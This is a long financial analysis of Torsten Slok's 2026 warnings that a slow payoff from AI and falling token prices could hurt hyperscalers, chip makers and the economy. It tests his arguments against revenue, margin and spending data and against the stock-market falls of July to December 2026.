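Fortune (2026) pointed out that falling token prices alone don't show whether businesses are getting more work out of each dollar or models have become so interchangeable that their makers can compete only on price.

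### When cheaper tokens raise revenue

Revenue from tokens is the price multiplied by the number sold. After a 40% price cut, customers have to buy 67% more tokens for revenue to stay the same. After a 90% cut, they have to buy ten times as many.

| Price per million tokens | Millions of tokens used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | $100 |
| $0.60 | 130 | $78 |
| $0.60 | 167 | $100 |
| $0.60 | 250 | $150 |
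| $0.10 | 1,000 | $100 |

Slok fears the outcome in the $78 row, where customers use 30% more tokens, and probably more computing, but revenue falls 22%. In the $150 row, demand is elastic, meaning that usage grows enough to more than make up for the lower price.

Lower revenue doesn't always mean lower profit. If the cost of producing a million tokens falls from $0.50 to $0.20, profit in the $78 row is $52, slightly more than the original $50. But this does little to help a hyperscaler, which has already paid for most of its chips and buildings. Newer chips make tokens cheaper to produce, but they don't reduce what the company spent on the old ones.

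Less than three weeks before his warning, Slok was optimistic on this question. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, Slok (2026) wrote that total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. He called this the Jevons paradox, the same effect he expects for lawyers and accountants. His evidence was an index from the data company Silicon Data. The trading firm Citadel Securities describes what appears to be the same index as a measure of "the price and mix" of tokens, which falls when customers switch to cheaper models. If that is right, Slok misread the index. Its doubling would mean that the average token had become more expensive, probably because customers had moved to better models, and would not show how total spending had changed.

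*Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) offered better evidence for elastic demand. Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, compared Silicon Data's prices with spending by more than 70,000 firms that use the payments company Ramp. The prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49% among the top 1% of these firms, 25% among the top 10% and 9% at the median firm. If prices were falling while spending rose, usage must have grown very fast.

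In August, however, the top 1% cut spending per employee by nearly 10%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. By Ramp's measure, the price businesses paid for a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing simpler models. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month.

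Some of July's extra spending may also have come from customers trying an expensive new product. In Ramp's data, the average price of OpenAI's tokens spiked that month after the company launched a new model, Sol. In August OpenAI's prices fell steeply, and the heaviest users spent less. That is the opposite of what elastic demand predicts, though one month is weak evidence. The top 1% still spent about a third more per employee in August than in June.

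Hyperscalers mostly don't sell tokens themselves, so a token price war hurts AI developers such as OpenAI first. Flight found that rental prices for AI chips had recovered since June while token prices kept falling. He read this as a tentative sign that cheaper tokens were increasing usage enough to keep the chips busy. This was good news for data center owners, at least while developers could keep paying their bills.

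### The July 9 note

In Apollo's July 9 note, Slok started from analysts' forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow would more than double over the coming years. Free cash flow can double easily from a low base. For example, a company that generates 100 from its operations and spends 85 on data centers has free cash flow of 15. If its operating cash grows 20% and its spending stays the same, free cash flow rises to 35. If operating cash grows only 10%, free cash flow rises to 25. Operating cash is then 8% lower than in the first case, but free cash flow is 29% lower.

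But few people expect spending to stay the same. Morgan Stanley expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend $700 billion in 2026 and hyperscaler spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to Zawya (2026), a business news site. If the company in the example increased its spending by 40%, its operating cash flow would have to rise by about 50% to double its free cash flow. So the forecasts can come true only if revenue grows very fast or construction slows sharply, and a slowdown would hurt the chip makers.

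In July, Alphabet was far from that surge. It had burned $5.9 billion in cash, and its capital spending came to 41% of revenue, according to Reuters figures in the newsletter The Signal.

Besides a slow payoff, Slok cited falling token prices and the growing use of Chinese models as reasons to doubt the forecasts. He wrote that among the 20 most used models, Chinese ones now accounted for more tokens than American ones. Token share probably overstates their commercial importance. If Chinese models had 55% of the tokens at a tenth of the American price, they would take in only about 11% of the revenue. Roytburg reported that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models.

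Chinese developers can still lower American prices without winning many American customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said GPT-5.6 Luna now cost 80% less than at launch, which made it cheaper than some Chinese models. The effect on hyperscalers is less clear, because many Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, and an American company that does so may well rent the computing power from Amazon or Microsoft.

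Slok expected three consequences if the payoff came late: weaker earnings, a sell-off across the market and more debt.

The effect on earnings is the most certain. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, so servers that cost $100 billion and last five years lower profits by $20 billion a year, whether or not customers use them.

If the largest shares fall, the sell-off follows almost automatically because they make up so much of the index. Apollo's chief executive put ten stocks at nearly half of the S&P 500. If those ten lost 20% and nothing else moved, the index would fall by nearly 10%, close to the usual threshold for a correction.

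Companies were borrowing to fund AI well before anyone could know whether the payoff was late. In *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*, Rogelberg (2026) cited a Bank of America estimate that five hyperscalers issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their annual average over the previous five years. Morgan Stanley estimated that AI-related borrowing worldwide reached nearly $236 billion in the first five months of 2026, and expected more than $500 billion for the full year. Slok said that AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2026).

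By late July, the extra yield that investors wanted for holding long-term bonds from Google, Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX and Meta was at its highest since March 2023, according to Fundstrat's *Who are Big Tech Companies Without Their Fortress Like Balance Sheets* (2026). The higher yield makes borrowing more expensive for these companies but does not mean that they are close to default.

### Would a recession follow?

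Slok concluded that a slower payoff "would risk tipping the economy into recession", and he called AI "the one thing" holding up the economy and markets. He was a little less dramatic later, estimating in November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth over three quarters, out of a total of roughly 2%.

If AI investment stayed at its current level, it would add nothing to growth. The rest of the economy would still have grown by about 0.7% over those three quarters, an annual rate of a little under 1%, which would be weak but not a recession. Output would shrink only if AI investment fell more than half as fast as it had been rising, or if the damage spread to other spending.

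Slok noted that his 1.3-point figure did not subtract imports. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so a cut in orders would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, and would hurt the United States less than the gross figure suggests. But people who lose money on shares spend less, and companies that pay more to borrow put off other investments. Slok did not estimate either effect.

There is also some tension between his steps, because earnings are squeezed and debt grows when companies keep building while revenue is late, whereas the recession requires them to stop. Both could happen if companies borrowed for a year or two and then gave up, but the recession would then come well after the first disappointing results. In mid-November, Slok was worried instead that strong demand might force the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates much more than markets expected. He cited an Atlanta Fed estimate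 of 3.5% growth for the fourth quarter.

### Margins along the supply chain

On August 7, Slok (2026) examined how profits are divided among the companies that supply AI. He sorted the companies into four layers and found that average operating margins ranged from 41% for chips and equipment to −59% for models and applications. In most industries, he noted, the company that deals with the final customer tends to earn the better margin. He used this comparison to argue that the boom's profits come from investors rather than customers, since AI developers pay their suppliers with capital they have raised. If he is right, chip and equipment companies can sustain their margins only as long as investors are willing to finance the losses on models and applications.

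Slok's sample is smallest in the layer that matters most, models and applications. That layer consists of only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it includes no company that only makes applications. The chip layer has eight companies, including Nvidia, Samsung and Micron, the cloud layer has ten, and the energy layer has six. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publishing regular accounts, so Slok used an outside estimate for each, from the first quarter for OpenAI and the second for Anthropic. The one-quarter difference matters because both companies are growing so fast.

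He also gave every company in a layer the same weight. Suppose one developer has revenue of 70 and a margin of 2%, and another has revenue of 30 and a margin of −120%. The simple average is −59%, but together they lose only 35% of their revenue. (These figures are invented. Slok published the average for the layer, not the two margins.)

Even at face value, a margin of −59% means that a company spends $159 for every $100 it takes in. Customers cover 63% of its costs and investors 37%, so "rather than" should have been "as well as". Some of the spending goes into training future models. A developer could cut that back if money ran short, though it might then lose customers to a rival with better models.

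Slok's account of where the chip makers' profits come from is incomplete too. Most of the chips go to hyperscalers, which have large businesses in advertising, software and retail. Meta buys chips mostly with money from its advertisers and increasingly with money from lenders. Its shareholders still take a risk, since Meta could have paid the cash out to them, but the purchase does not depend on whether OpenAI can raise another funding round.

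In October, Slok added that venture-backed firms dominate the heaviest spending on tokens. If so, some of the money that AI developers count as customer revenue also comes from investors, through the firms they fund. But venture-backed firms can have paying customers too, and the pattern depends on which firms are in the sample. Ramp's figures, for example, cover its own clients rather than a random selection of US businesses, and rank them by spending per employee. A start-up with ten employees can therefore rank far above a bank that spends a hundred times as much on tokens.

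Demand is concentrated. Kharazian's top 1% of firms account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and they spend about $7,200 per employee per month. According to Flight, monthly spending per employee at the median firm rose by only $9.63 between October 2023 and July 2026. The developers would lose little revenue if most firms in the sample stopped using AI, but they would lose a lot if a few hundred heavy users cut their spending.

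### The central bankers' warning and Zitron's

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by the world's central banks, published a similar warning two days before Slok's June note. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) put AI capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers at over $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 combined, more than their earnings and free cash flow could support. The BIS warned that disappointing returns could end in a "protracted investment bust".

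The BIS has a different explanation from Slok's. It thinks companies may be overspending because they expect only a few winners. Suppose four companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each believes it has a one-in-three chance of taking all of it. Each can justify spending $30 billion, but together they spend $120 billion, so the industry loses money even if the market is as large as they hoped. This kind of bust could happen even if AI paid off quickly and tokens weren't cheap.

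The BIS also worried about circular financing, in which a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer that has agreed to buy its chips or computing. The supplier's money then comes back as revenue. Such deals can be sensible when the developer has real customers, but they make demand harder for outsiders to judge. The BIS also said companies disclose the terms poorly.

It listed the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet boom of the 1990s as precedents. All four rested on real breakthroughs and ended in recession. The comparison is weaker than it looks because these booms are famous for ending badly. A fair test would also include investment booms that faded without much harm.

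Earlier in the year, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate", provided AI companies met the high expectations for their earnings. By July, another BIS bulletin, *AI and the global economy* (2026), described the boom as "increasingly debt-financed" and its productivity gains as uncertain.

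Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI boom, went much further. His main example in *The AI Industry Is Losing*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, was the software and cloud company Oracle. Oracle's free cash flow was −$23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. It owed $129.5 billion, had nearly $38 billion in lease commitments, and had signed another $260 billion of leases that had not yet started. Zitron argued that Oracle had taken on these obligations, nearly $430 billion in total, for the benefit of one customer, OpenAI, which had promised to buy $300 billion of computing.

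He had attacked the contract from the beginning. In Fortune's *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’* (2025), he predicted that it would leave OpenAI out of cash within a few years. Spread over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue was running at about $48 billion a year in late July 2026, judging by figures in Axios (2026). OpenAI is growing quickly and its revenue could reach $60 billion a year, but it has other bills to pay, and Oracle owes its lenders and landlords whatever happens.

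Zitron's argument is convincing about Oracle, which has bet unusually heavily on one customer, but weaker when he extends it to the whole industry. On Bloomberg in July, he said hyperscalers' capital spending mostly builds infrastructure for two unprofitable companies. He cited estimates from the bank UBS, reported by PPC Land (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply 27% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026 and more than 48% in 2027.

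Those shares are high, but the developers' customers pay for part of them. If investors cover 37% of the two developers' costs, as Slok's margin implies, then about 10% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026 comes from investors through the developers, and about 18% in 2027 if their margins do not improve. More revenue than that is at risk, because if a developer failed, Google Cloud would at first lose all of that developer's business, including the part that customers had been paying for.

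### What customers pay

The writer Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. Forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, also estimated $100 billion. Axios reported about $120 billion, 60% of it Anthropic's. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing, put the total at about $90 billion in August.

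Annualized revenue is a recent month's sales projected over a year, so the companies had not taken in $100 billion. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, explained that Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the previous 28 days by 13. By that measure, its revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion around the middle of 2026. Evans also said that Anthropic counts revenue before paying the partners that run its models, while OpenAI counts it afterwards. The combined total therefore mixes two methods, and the difference makes Anthropic look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI.

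Revenue totals for the whole industry have a worse problem, because they can count the same dollar several times as it passes between companies. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, a coding tool. About $60 goes to an AI developer such as Anthropic, which passes about $30 on to a cloud company. The three companies' revenues add up to about $190, although the customer paid only $100. The research firm Exponential View removed this double counting and still found generative AI revenue running at $175 billion a year.

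Wing put planned capital spending by the four largest hyperscalers at about $740 billion for 2026, after $410 billion in 2025. Data centers and chips last for years, so a year's revenue should be compared with only part of that spending. If they last six years on average, the two years of spending add about $190 billion a year in depreciation, before electricity, staff or any return for investors. In the Cursor example, half of the developer's revenue goes to the cloud company. If half of the $175 billion reached the owners of data centers, they would receive about $88 billion.

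On these rough assumptions, revenue would have to more than double to pay for the equipment. The gap is smaller in practice because hyperscalers also use the new data centers for ordinary cloud services and to improve their own advertising and search. Their cloud revenue reached $106.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, according to Flight. Still, the growth rate of AI revenue matters much more than the $100 billion itself. At the pace of early 2026, AI revenue would reach the required level within a year or so, but if it levels off, the companies will have built far too much.

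The evidence on growth became less clear over the year. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By September, Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were steering employees away from the most expensive models by default. In October, the investor and author Edward Conard summarized an analysis in *Compute demand falters as token spend slows* (2026). The analysis found that demand for computing depends on its price and that hyperscalers' returns on capital were shrinking.

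Friar said OpenAI's revenue from businesses had grown 32% between June and July, so the slowdown did not affect every company equally. Kharazian thought OpenAI was gaining its share of tokens through low prices. Since the start of August, OpenAI had cut its average price by 38%, to 48 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic's had fallen 22%, to 90 cents. He thought Anthropic still had some power to charge more than OpenAI, but that this power was "wearing down".

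The hyperscalers could rely on their other businesses to get through a year or two of disappointing AI revenue. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave are much less able to do this, because they borrow to build data centers before they have tenants. Morgan Stanley estimated that up to $300 billion of bonds financing such projects could be vulnerable if token prices fall.

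## What share prices did from July to December 2026

Chip makers' shares began to fall the day after Slok published his June note. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies traded in the United States, had gained more than 80% in the first half of the year. It lost 6.3% on July 1 and 5.4% on July 2, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*. The two losses compound to 11.4%, and the headline's 12% is their sum, rounded up.

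The timing is probably a coincidence. Investors pulled about $11 billion out of US chip funds in the week that ended on June 24, the largest weekly outflow of the century, according to Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026). That was before the note, which Fortune did not cover until July 6.

### Chip shares in July

Much of the money seems to have stayed in the stock market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, closed at a record 52,900 on July 2, partly because Apple jumped 5% on a report about foldable iPhones. Constantin described a shift from chip makers to business software companies. If investors bought those companies because they sell AI, they still expected customers to pay for it soon. However, software shares had fallen on fears of AI, so some investors may have bought them because they now expected AI to spread more slowly.

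By July 13, the chip index was more than 11% below its June record but still up 83% for the year. Reuters attributed investors' unease to high valuations and doubts about how long the boom in capital spending would last. Most analysts expected the boom to continue, and Bank of America forecast that cloud and AI capital spending would approach $1.5 trillion by 2027. Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at Interactive Brokers, asked how long such extreme earnings growth could go on. Investors would ask the same question after any shortage that had pushed up prices, even if AI's customers were doing well.

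Four days later, ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) described a slump that had lasted, on and off, for about a month. Shares in the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC fell more than 3% because it planned to spend more on new capacity, even though it had just reported better profit and revenue than expected. Analysts mentioned profit-taking, a possible rise in interest rates and worry about the size of AI investment. Critics argued, much as Slok had, that there was little evidence AI gave businesses enough value to justify the cost, and that it had to deliver within years rather than decades. Micron's shares had risen 209% since January, so investors had good reason to sell some of them whatever they thought of AI.

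July's slump did not turn into a general repricing. The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on October 6, according to *The S&P 500 Just Had the Second-Biggest Point Gain in Its History* (Ehsan, 2026).

### From October's record to November's low

AI shares started falling again in October, and this time lenders were worried too. By October 24, shares in CoreWeave, the smaller cloud company, had lost more than 30% in a month, as Ma (2026) reported in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*. Insuring Meta's debt against default for five years cost a record 1.15% of the debt per year, and insuring CoreWeave's cost 11.45%. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, these prices imply a yearly default risk of about 2% for Meta and 19% for CoreWeave. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

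The table shows how the S&P 500 moved after its record. The levels for November 5 and December 1 are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

| Close | S&P 500 | Below record | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 7,818.93 | 0% | Record close |
| November 4 | 7,688.62 | 1.7% | Rally after the midterm elections |
| November 5 | about 7,350 | 6.0% | AI shares plunge |
| November 13 | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | Nvidia's chief executive has resigned the day before |
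| November 19 | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| November 20 | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | Chip index falls 10.7% in a day |
| November 23 | 7,237.17 | 7.4% | Nvidia's chief executive returns |
| December 1 | about 7,400 | 5.3% | Rebound continues |
| December 4 | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | OpenAI reportedly falls behind its revenue target |

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% the next day, as oil prices fell and investors seemed to hope for steadier policy (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On November 5 the S&P 500 dropped 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025 (Ro, 2026, *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, The Next Web reported. That put it in a correction, about 12% below its October record. The S&P 500 fell for the fourth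 week in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*).

Prices then partly recovered, and the S&P 500 was back at 7,561.67 on November 13, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). But Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the day before, amid a scandal that included the suspected diversion of the company's chips to China. Over the next few days, technical failures hit Microsoft, several large banks, Apple and US air traffic. Ro counted these failures among the events that shook investors' confidence.

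The following week's fall of 8.6% was the worst since April 2025. The selling was broad at first. From Monday to Thursday, the Dow lost 6.2% and the Nasdaq 5.0%, and more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell on Thursday, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday, the Nasdaq fell 5.3% to 22,617.73 while most shares outside technology rose, as NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported. Doubts about AI's payoff probably did not cause the whole week's fall, because the Dow, which has less technology in it, did worse than the Nasdaq over the first four days.

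On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Nvidia's shares rose 31%, the S&P 500 rose 4.73%, and the Nasdaq rose 6.51%. The week was the market's best in more than a year (Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*).

AI shares fell again on December 4. The S&P 500 lost 1.47% and the Nasdaq fell 2.37% to 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The S&P 500 was still 6.6% higher than at the start of the year.

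### Which causes match Slok's argument

Slok argued that AI's customers would earn too little from it, or earn it too late, and that investors would then lower the profits they expect from AI companies. The reported causes of the December 4 fall match this argument most closely. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described a deeper worry about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day even though the index dropped, as one would expect if investors were mainly reconsidering AI.

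That worry came from news about customers' spending. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. Revenue had barely grown since late July, when it was about $48 billion a year. Shares of Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

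But flat revenue at OpenAI alone does not show that customers have stopped gaining from AI. OpenAI had cut its token prices steeply since August, so customers could have used its models far more for the same money. Xinhua also mentioned a muted response to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, so some customers may have moved to rivals. If lower prices kept revenue flat, that would fit Slok's second warning, that cheap tokens could leave the industry with too little revenue, better than his warning about a slow payoff. If OpenAI lost customers to rivals, that would fit neither warning very well.

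The drop on December 4 also had an unrelated cause. Nvidia weighed on the market more than any other company. Its shares fell 7.81% after the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) begins its account of the day with Semafor's report. A weak jobs report came out the same morning, but it also led traders to expect fewer interest rate rises in 2027, which tends to help share prices.

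The reported causes of November's market moves that fit Slok's argument were mostly general doubts about AI investment. On the 5th, Reuters mentioned worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. On the 20th, NPR reported concern that AI companies' market values and heavy spending were unjustified. Neither cited new evidence that hospitals, banks or manufacturers were gaining less from AI than investors had thought.

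Financing worries match Slok's July 9 note, where he expected a late payoff to leave companies with more debt. SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt in November, according to *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But borrowing was expensive for everyone. Inflation was high, the ten-year US government bond yielded about 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. The gap of more than three percentage points between SpaceX's yield and the government's is better evidence of doubts about the company than the 8.3% yield, though some gap is normal for corporate debt.

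In the midterm elections, voters passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow data center construction, Gioino reported. On November 4, the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, fell 13%, while some of the largest technology companies rose. That pattern makes sense if investors expected less construction, because suppliers would sell less, while hyperscalers would spend less and might be able to charge more for the computing they already had. The ballot measures limited supply, whereas Slok's argument is about too little demand at a profitable price. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) and *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) also linked the November 5 fall to fears for data centers.

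Several other causes, including Huang's resignation, the technical failures and President Trump's November 20 threat of a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad, have nothing to do with AI's payoff.

The rebound shows how much one of these causes, Huang's absence, mattered. The S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025 on his return, although it did not change whether an insurer can make money from AI. In March, Nvidia made up 7.58% of a large fund that tracks the index. At that weight, its jump would have added about 2.3 percentage points to the index, or half the day's gain. The real contribution was probably smaller, because Nvidia's weight had likely shrunk by November. The rest came from other shares, and Ehsan thought part of the rise came from investors reversing crowded bets.

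None of these accounts says that Slok's June note moved prices. Ma wrote that Slok was "on a warpath" in the third week of October, but said only that his notes came as AI shares were tumbling. Some investors surely read the notes, and if they had sold because of them, the fall would have been evidence of his influence rather than his accuracy.

### How investors and strategists read the fall

Fortune's October 24 headline cited "a top economist" on the "core economic flaw" in the optimists' case. The economist was Slok, so the article adds a new argument from him but no independent support. Ma quotes him as saying that the "marginal cost of producing compute exceeds the marginal benefit" to users, meaning that one more unit of computing costs more to supply than it is worth to the customer.

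This claim is stronger than the one in June. A company normally stops buying tokens once another dollar's worth brings in less than a dollar. If companies judge this correctly, the last token they buy is worth about what they pay for it, so Slok's claim can hold only if suppliers charge less than the token costs to produce. Suppose a customer pays $1.00 for tokens. If the electricity, staff and chips needed to produce them cost $1.20, investors cover the $0.20 difference and the business cannot last. If they cost $0.60, the developer earns $0.40 toward training its next model but may still report a large overall loss.

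Slok's August figure, an operating margin of −59% for models and applications, includes the cost of training, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. His claim could also hold if companies overestimate what AI does for them. Many have trouble measuring this, so they may be overestimating it, but we should then see them cut back as they learn more. Slok saw the slowdown in token spending as a sign of this, but it is as ambiguous as the token optimization he cited in June.

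Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at the investment firm Baird, expressed the view closest to Slok's in November. He told the Associated Press that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit and keep supporting the stock market. He was talking about spending, while Slok had warned about customers' productivity. Antonelli also did not think the wider rise in share prices since 2022 was over.

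Most of the strategists Lichtenberg quoted expected the fall to pass. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade attributed it largely to sentiment, and David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management said technology shares had been overdue for a correction. Benedicte Lowe of the bank BNP Paribas described "panic selling" by investors trying to judge whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked. If she was right, part of the fall had little to do with AI's profits.

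Ed Yardeni, an economist who runs his own research firm, argued in *Tug-of-War* (Yardeni, 2026), published on December 1, that economic fundamentals did not warrant the extent of November's sell-off, which he called an "AI Panic Attack". He noted that the S&P 500 had risen 7.1% from its November 20 low, which he had called the bottom on November 21. Since September 15, he had been predicting that there would be buying opportunities after the midterms.

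Yardeni's call has held up so far, but it is weak evidence about AI because about two thirds of the rebound came on the day Huang returned, which Yardeni could hardly have foreseen. He agreed with Slok that markets were increasingly pricing in an AI investment bust and an economic slowdown, but the two disagree about whether that fear was reasonable. Strong growth and profits in 2026 support Yardeni on the near term, but they do little to answer Slok's question about what AI's customers will be earning in 2028 or 2030.

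Technology and chip stocks fell much more than the wider market in November, as Slok would have expected. By Yardeni's figures, the S&P 500 fell 3.1% that month, its technology sector 9.7% and the chip index 11.7%. Over October and November, the chip index lost a quarter of its value, 24/7 Wall St. reported. A delayed payoff from AI would hurt chip makers most if it led hyperscalers to stop building, but construction bans, higher borrowing costs or a scandal at Nvidia would also hurt chip makers most.

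### The wider economy

In the larger scenario in Slok's July 9 note, a slow payoff from AI would weaken earnings, spread losses across the market, add to debt and risk a recession. Share prices fell and AI companies borrowed heavily, but analysts were still raising their earnings forecasts for the S&P 500 on November 20, according to Ro. There was no recession, and the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate.

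This is good evidence that July's fall in chip shares did no serious damage to the economy. It does not cover the autumn sell-off, because the quarter ended six days before the S&P 500 reached its record. Axios attributed the upward revision partly to consumer spending and partly to business investment driven by the AI build-out, so some of the growth came from the same spending that Slok thinks companies will cut if they see no return.

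The first figures from after the sell-off were mixed. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, after adding 144,000 in October. Economists had expected a gain of 85,000 to 90,000 for November. Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but ING economist James Knightley said this was mostly because people had left the workforce. One month of jobs data is noisy, and officials often revise it.

The University of Michigan's November survey also gave a small sign of how falling share prices could affect spending. People with the largest shareholdings reported that their personal finances had worsened, which the survey's director linked to the turmoil in AI shares. Overall consumer sentiment improved sharply, though, helped by lower gas prices.

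### Why a price fall cannot prove him right

Slok's warning depended on the productivity gains taking five years, and by December 2026 nobody could know whether they would. Investors may have come to expect a slow payoff, but they could be wrong, as Slok thinks they were when they expected a fast one.

The size of the fall is not enough to identify its cause either. In the earlier example of a company whose cash doubles, a five-year delay cut its value by 13%, and a rise of one percentage point in the discount rate cut it by 14%. The S&P 500's fall of 11.6% could have come from either or both.

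On November 20, the ten-year government bond yield fell from 5.04% to 4.93%, so higher safe interest rates cannot explain that day's drop in share prices. Investors must have demanded more compensation for risk, expected lower profits, or sold for reasons unrelated to value. Analysts' rising forecasts make it less likely that investors suddenly lost faith in the next year's profits, but these forecasts do not cover the later years that matter more to Slok's argument.

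Corrections are also fairly common. Larkin counted 15 from record highs since 1983, or about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of one beginning within five months of a random date is about one in seven, so the November fall is only modest evidence that Slok was right about the slow payoff. If a correction was twice as likely if he was right as if he was wrong, someone who had given him even odds should have raised them to about 67% after the fall. The increase should have been smaller once they took into account how much of the selling followed an election and a scandal at Nvidia.

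A full recovery would not have proved Slok wrong either. Share prices could return to their record because investors still expect a fast payoff from AI, and he thinks that expectation is mistaken.
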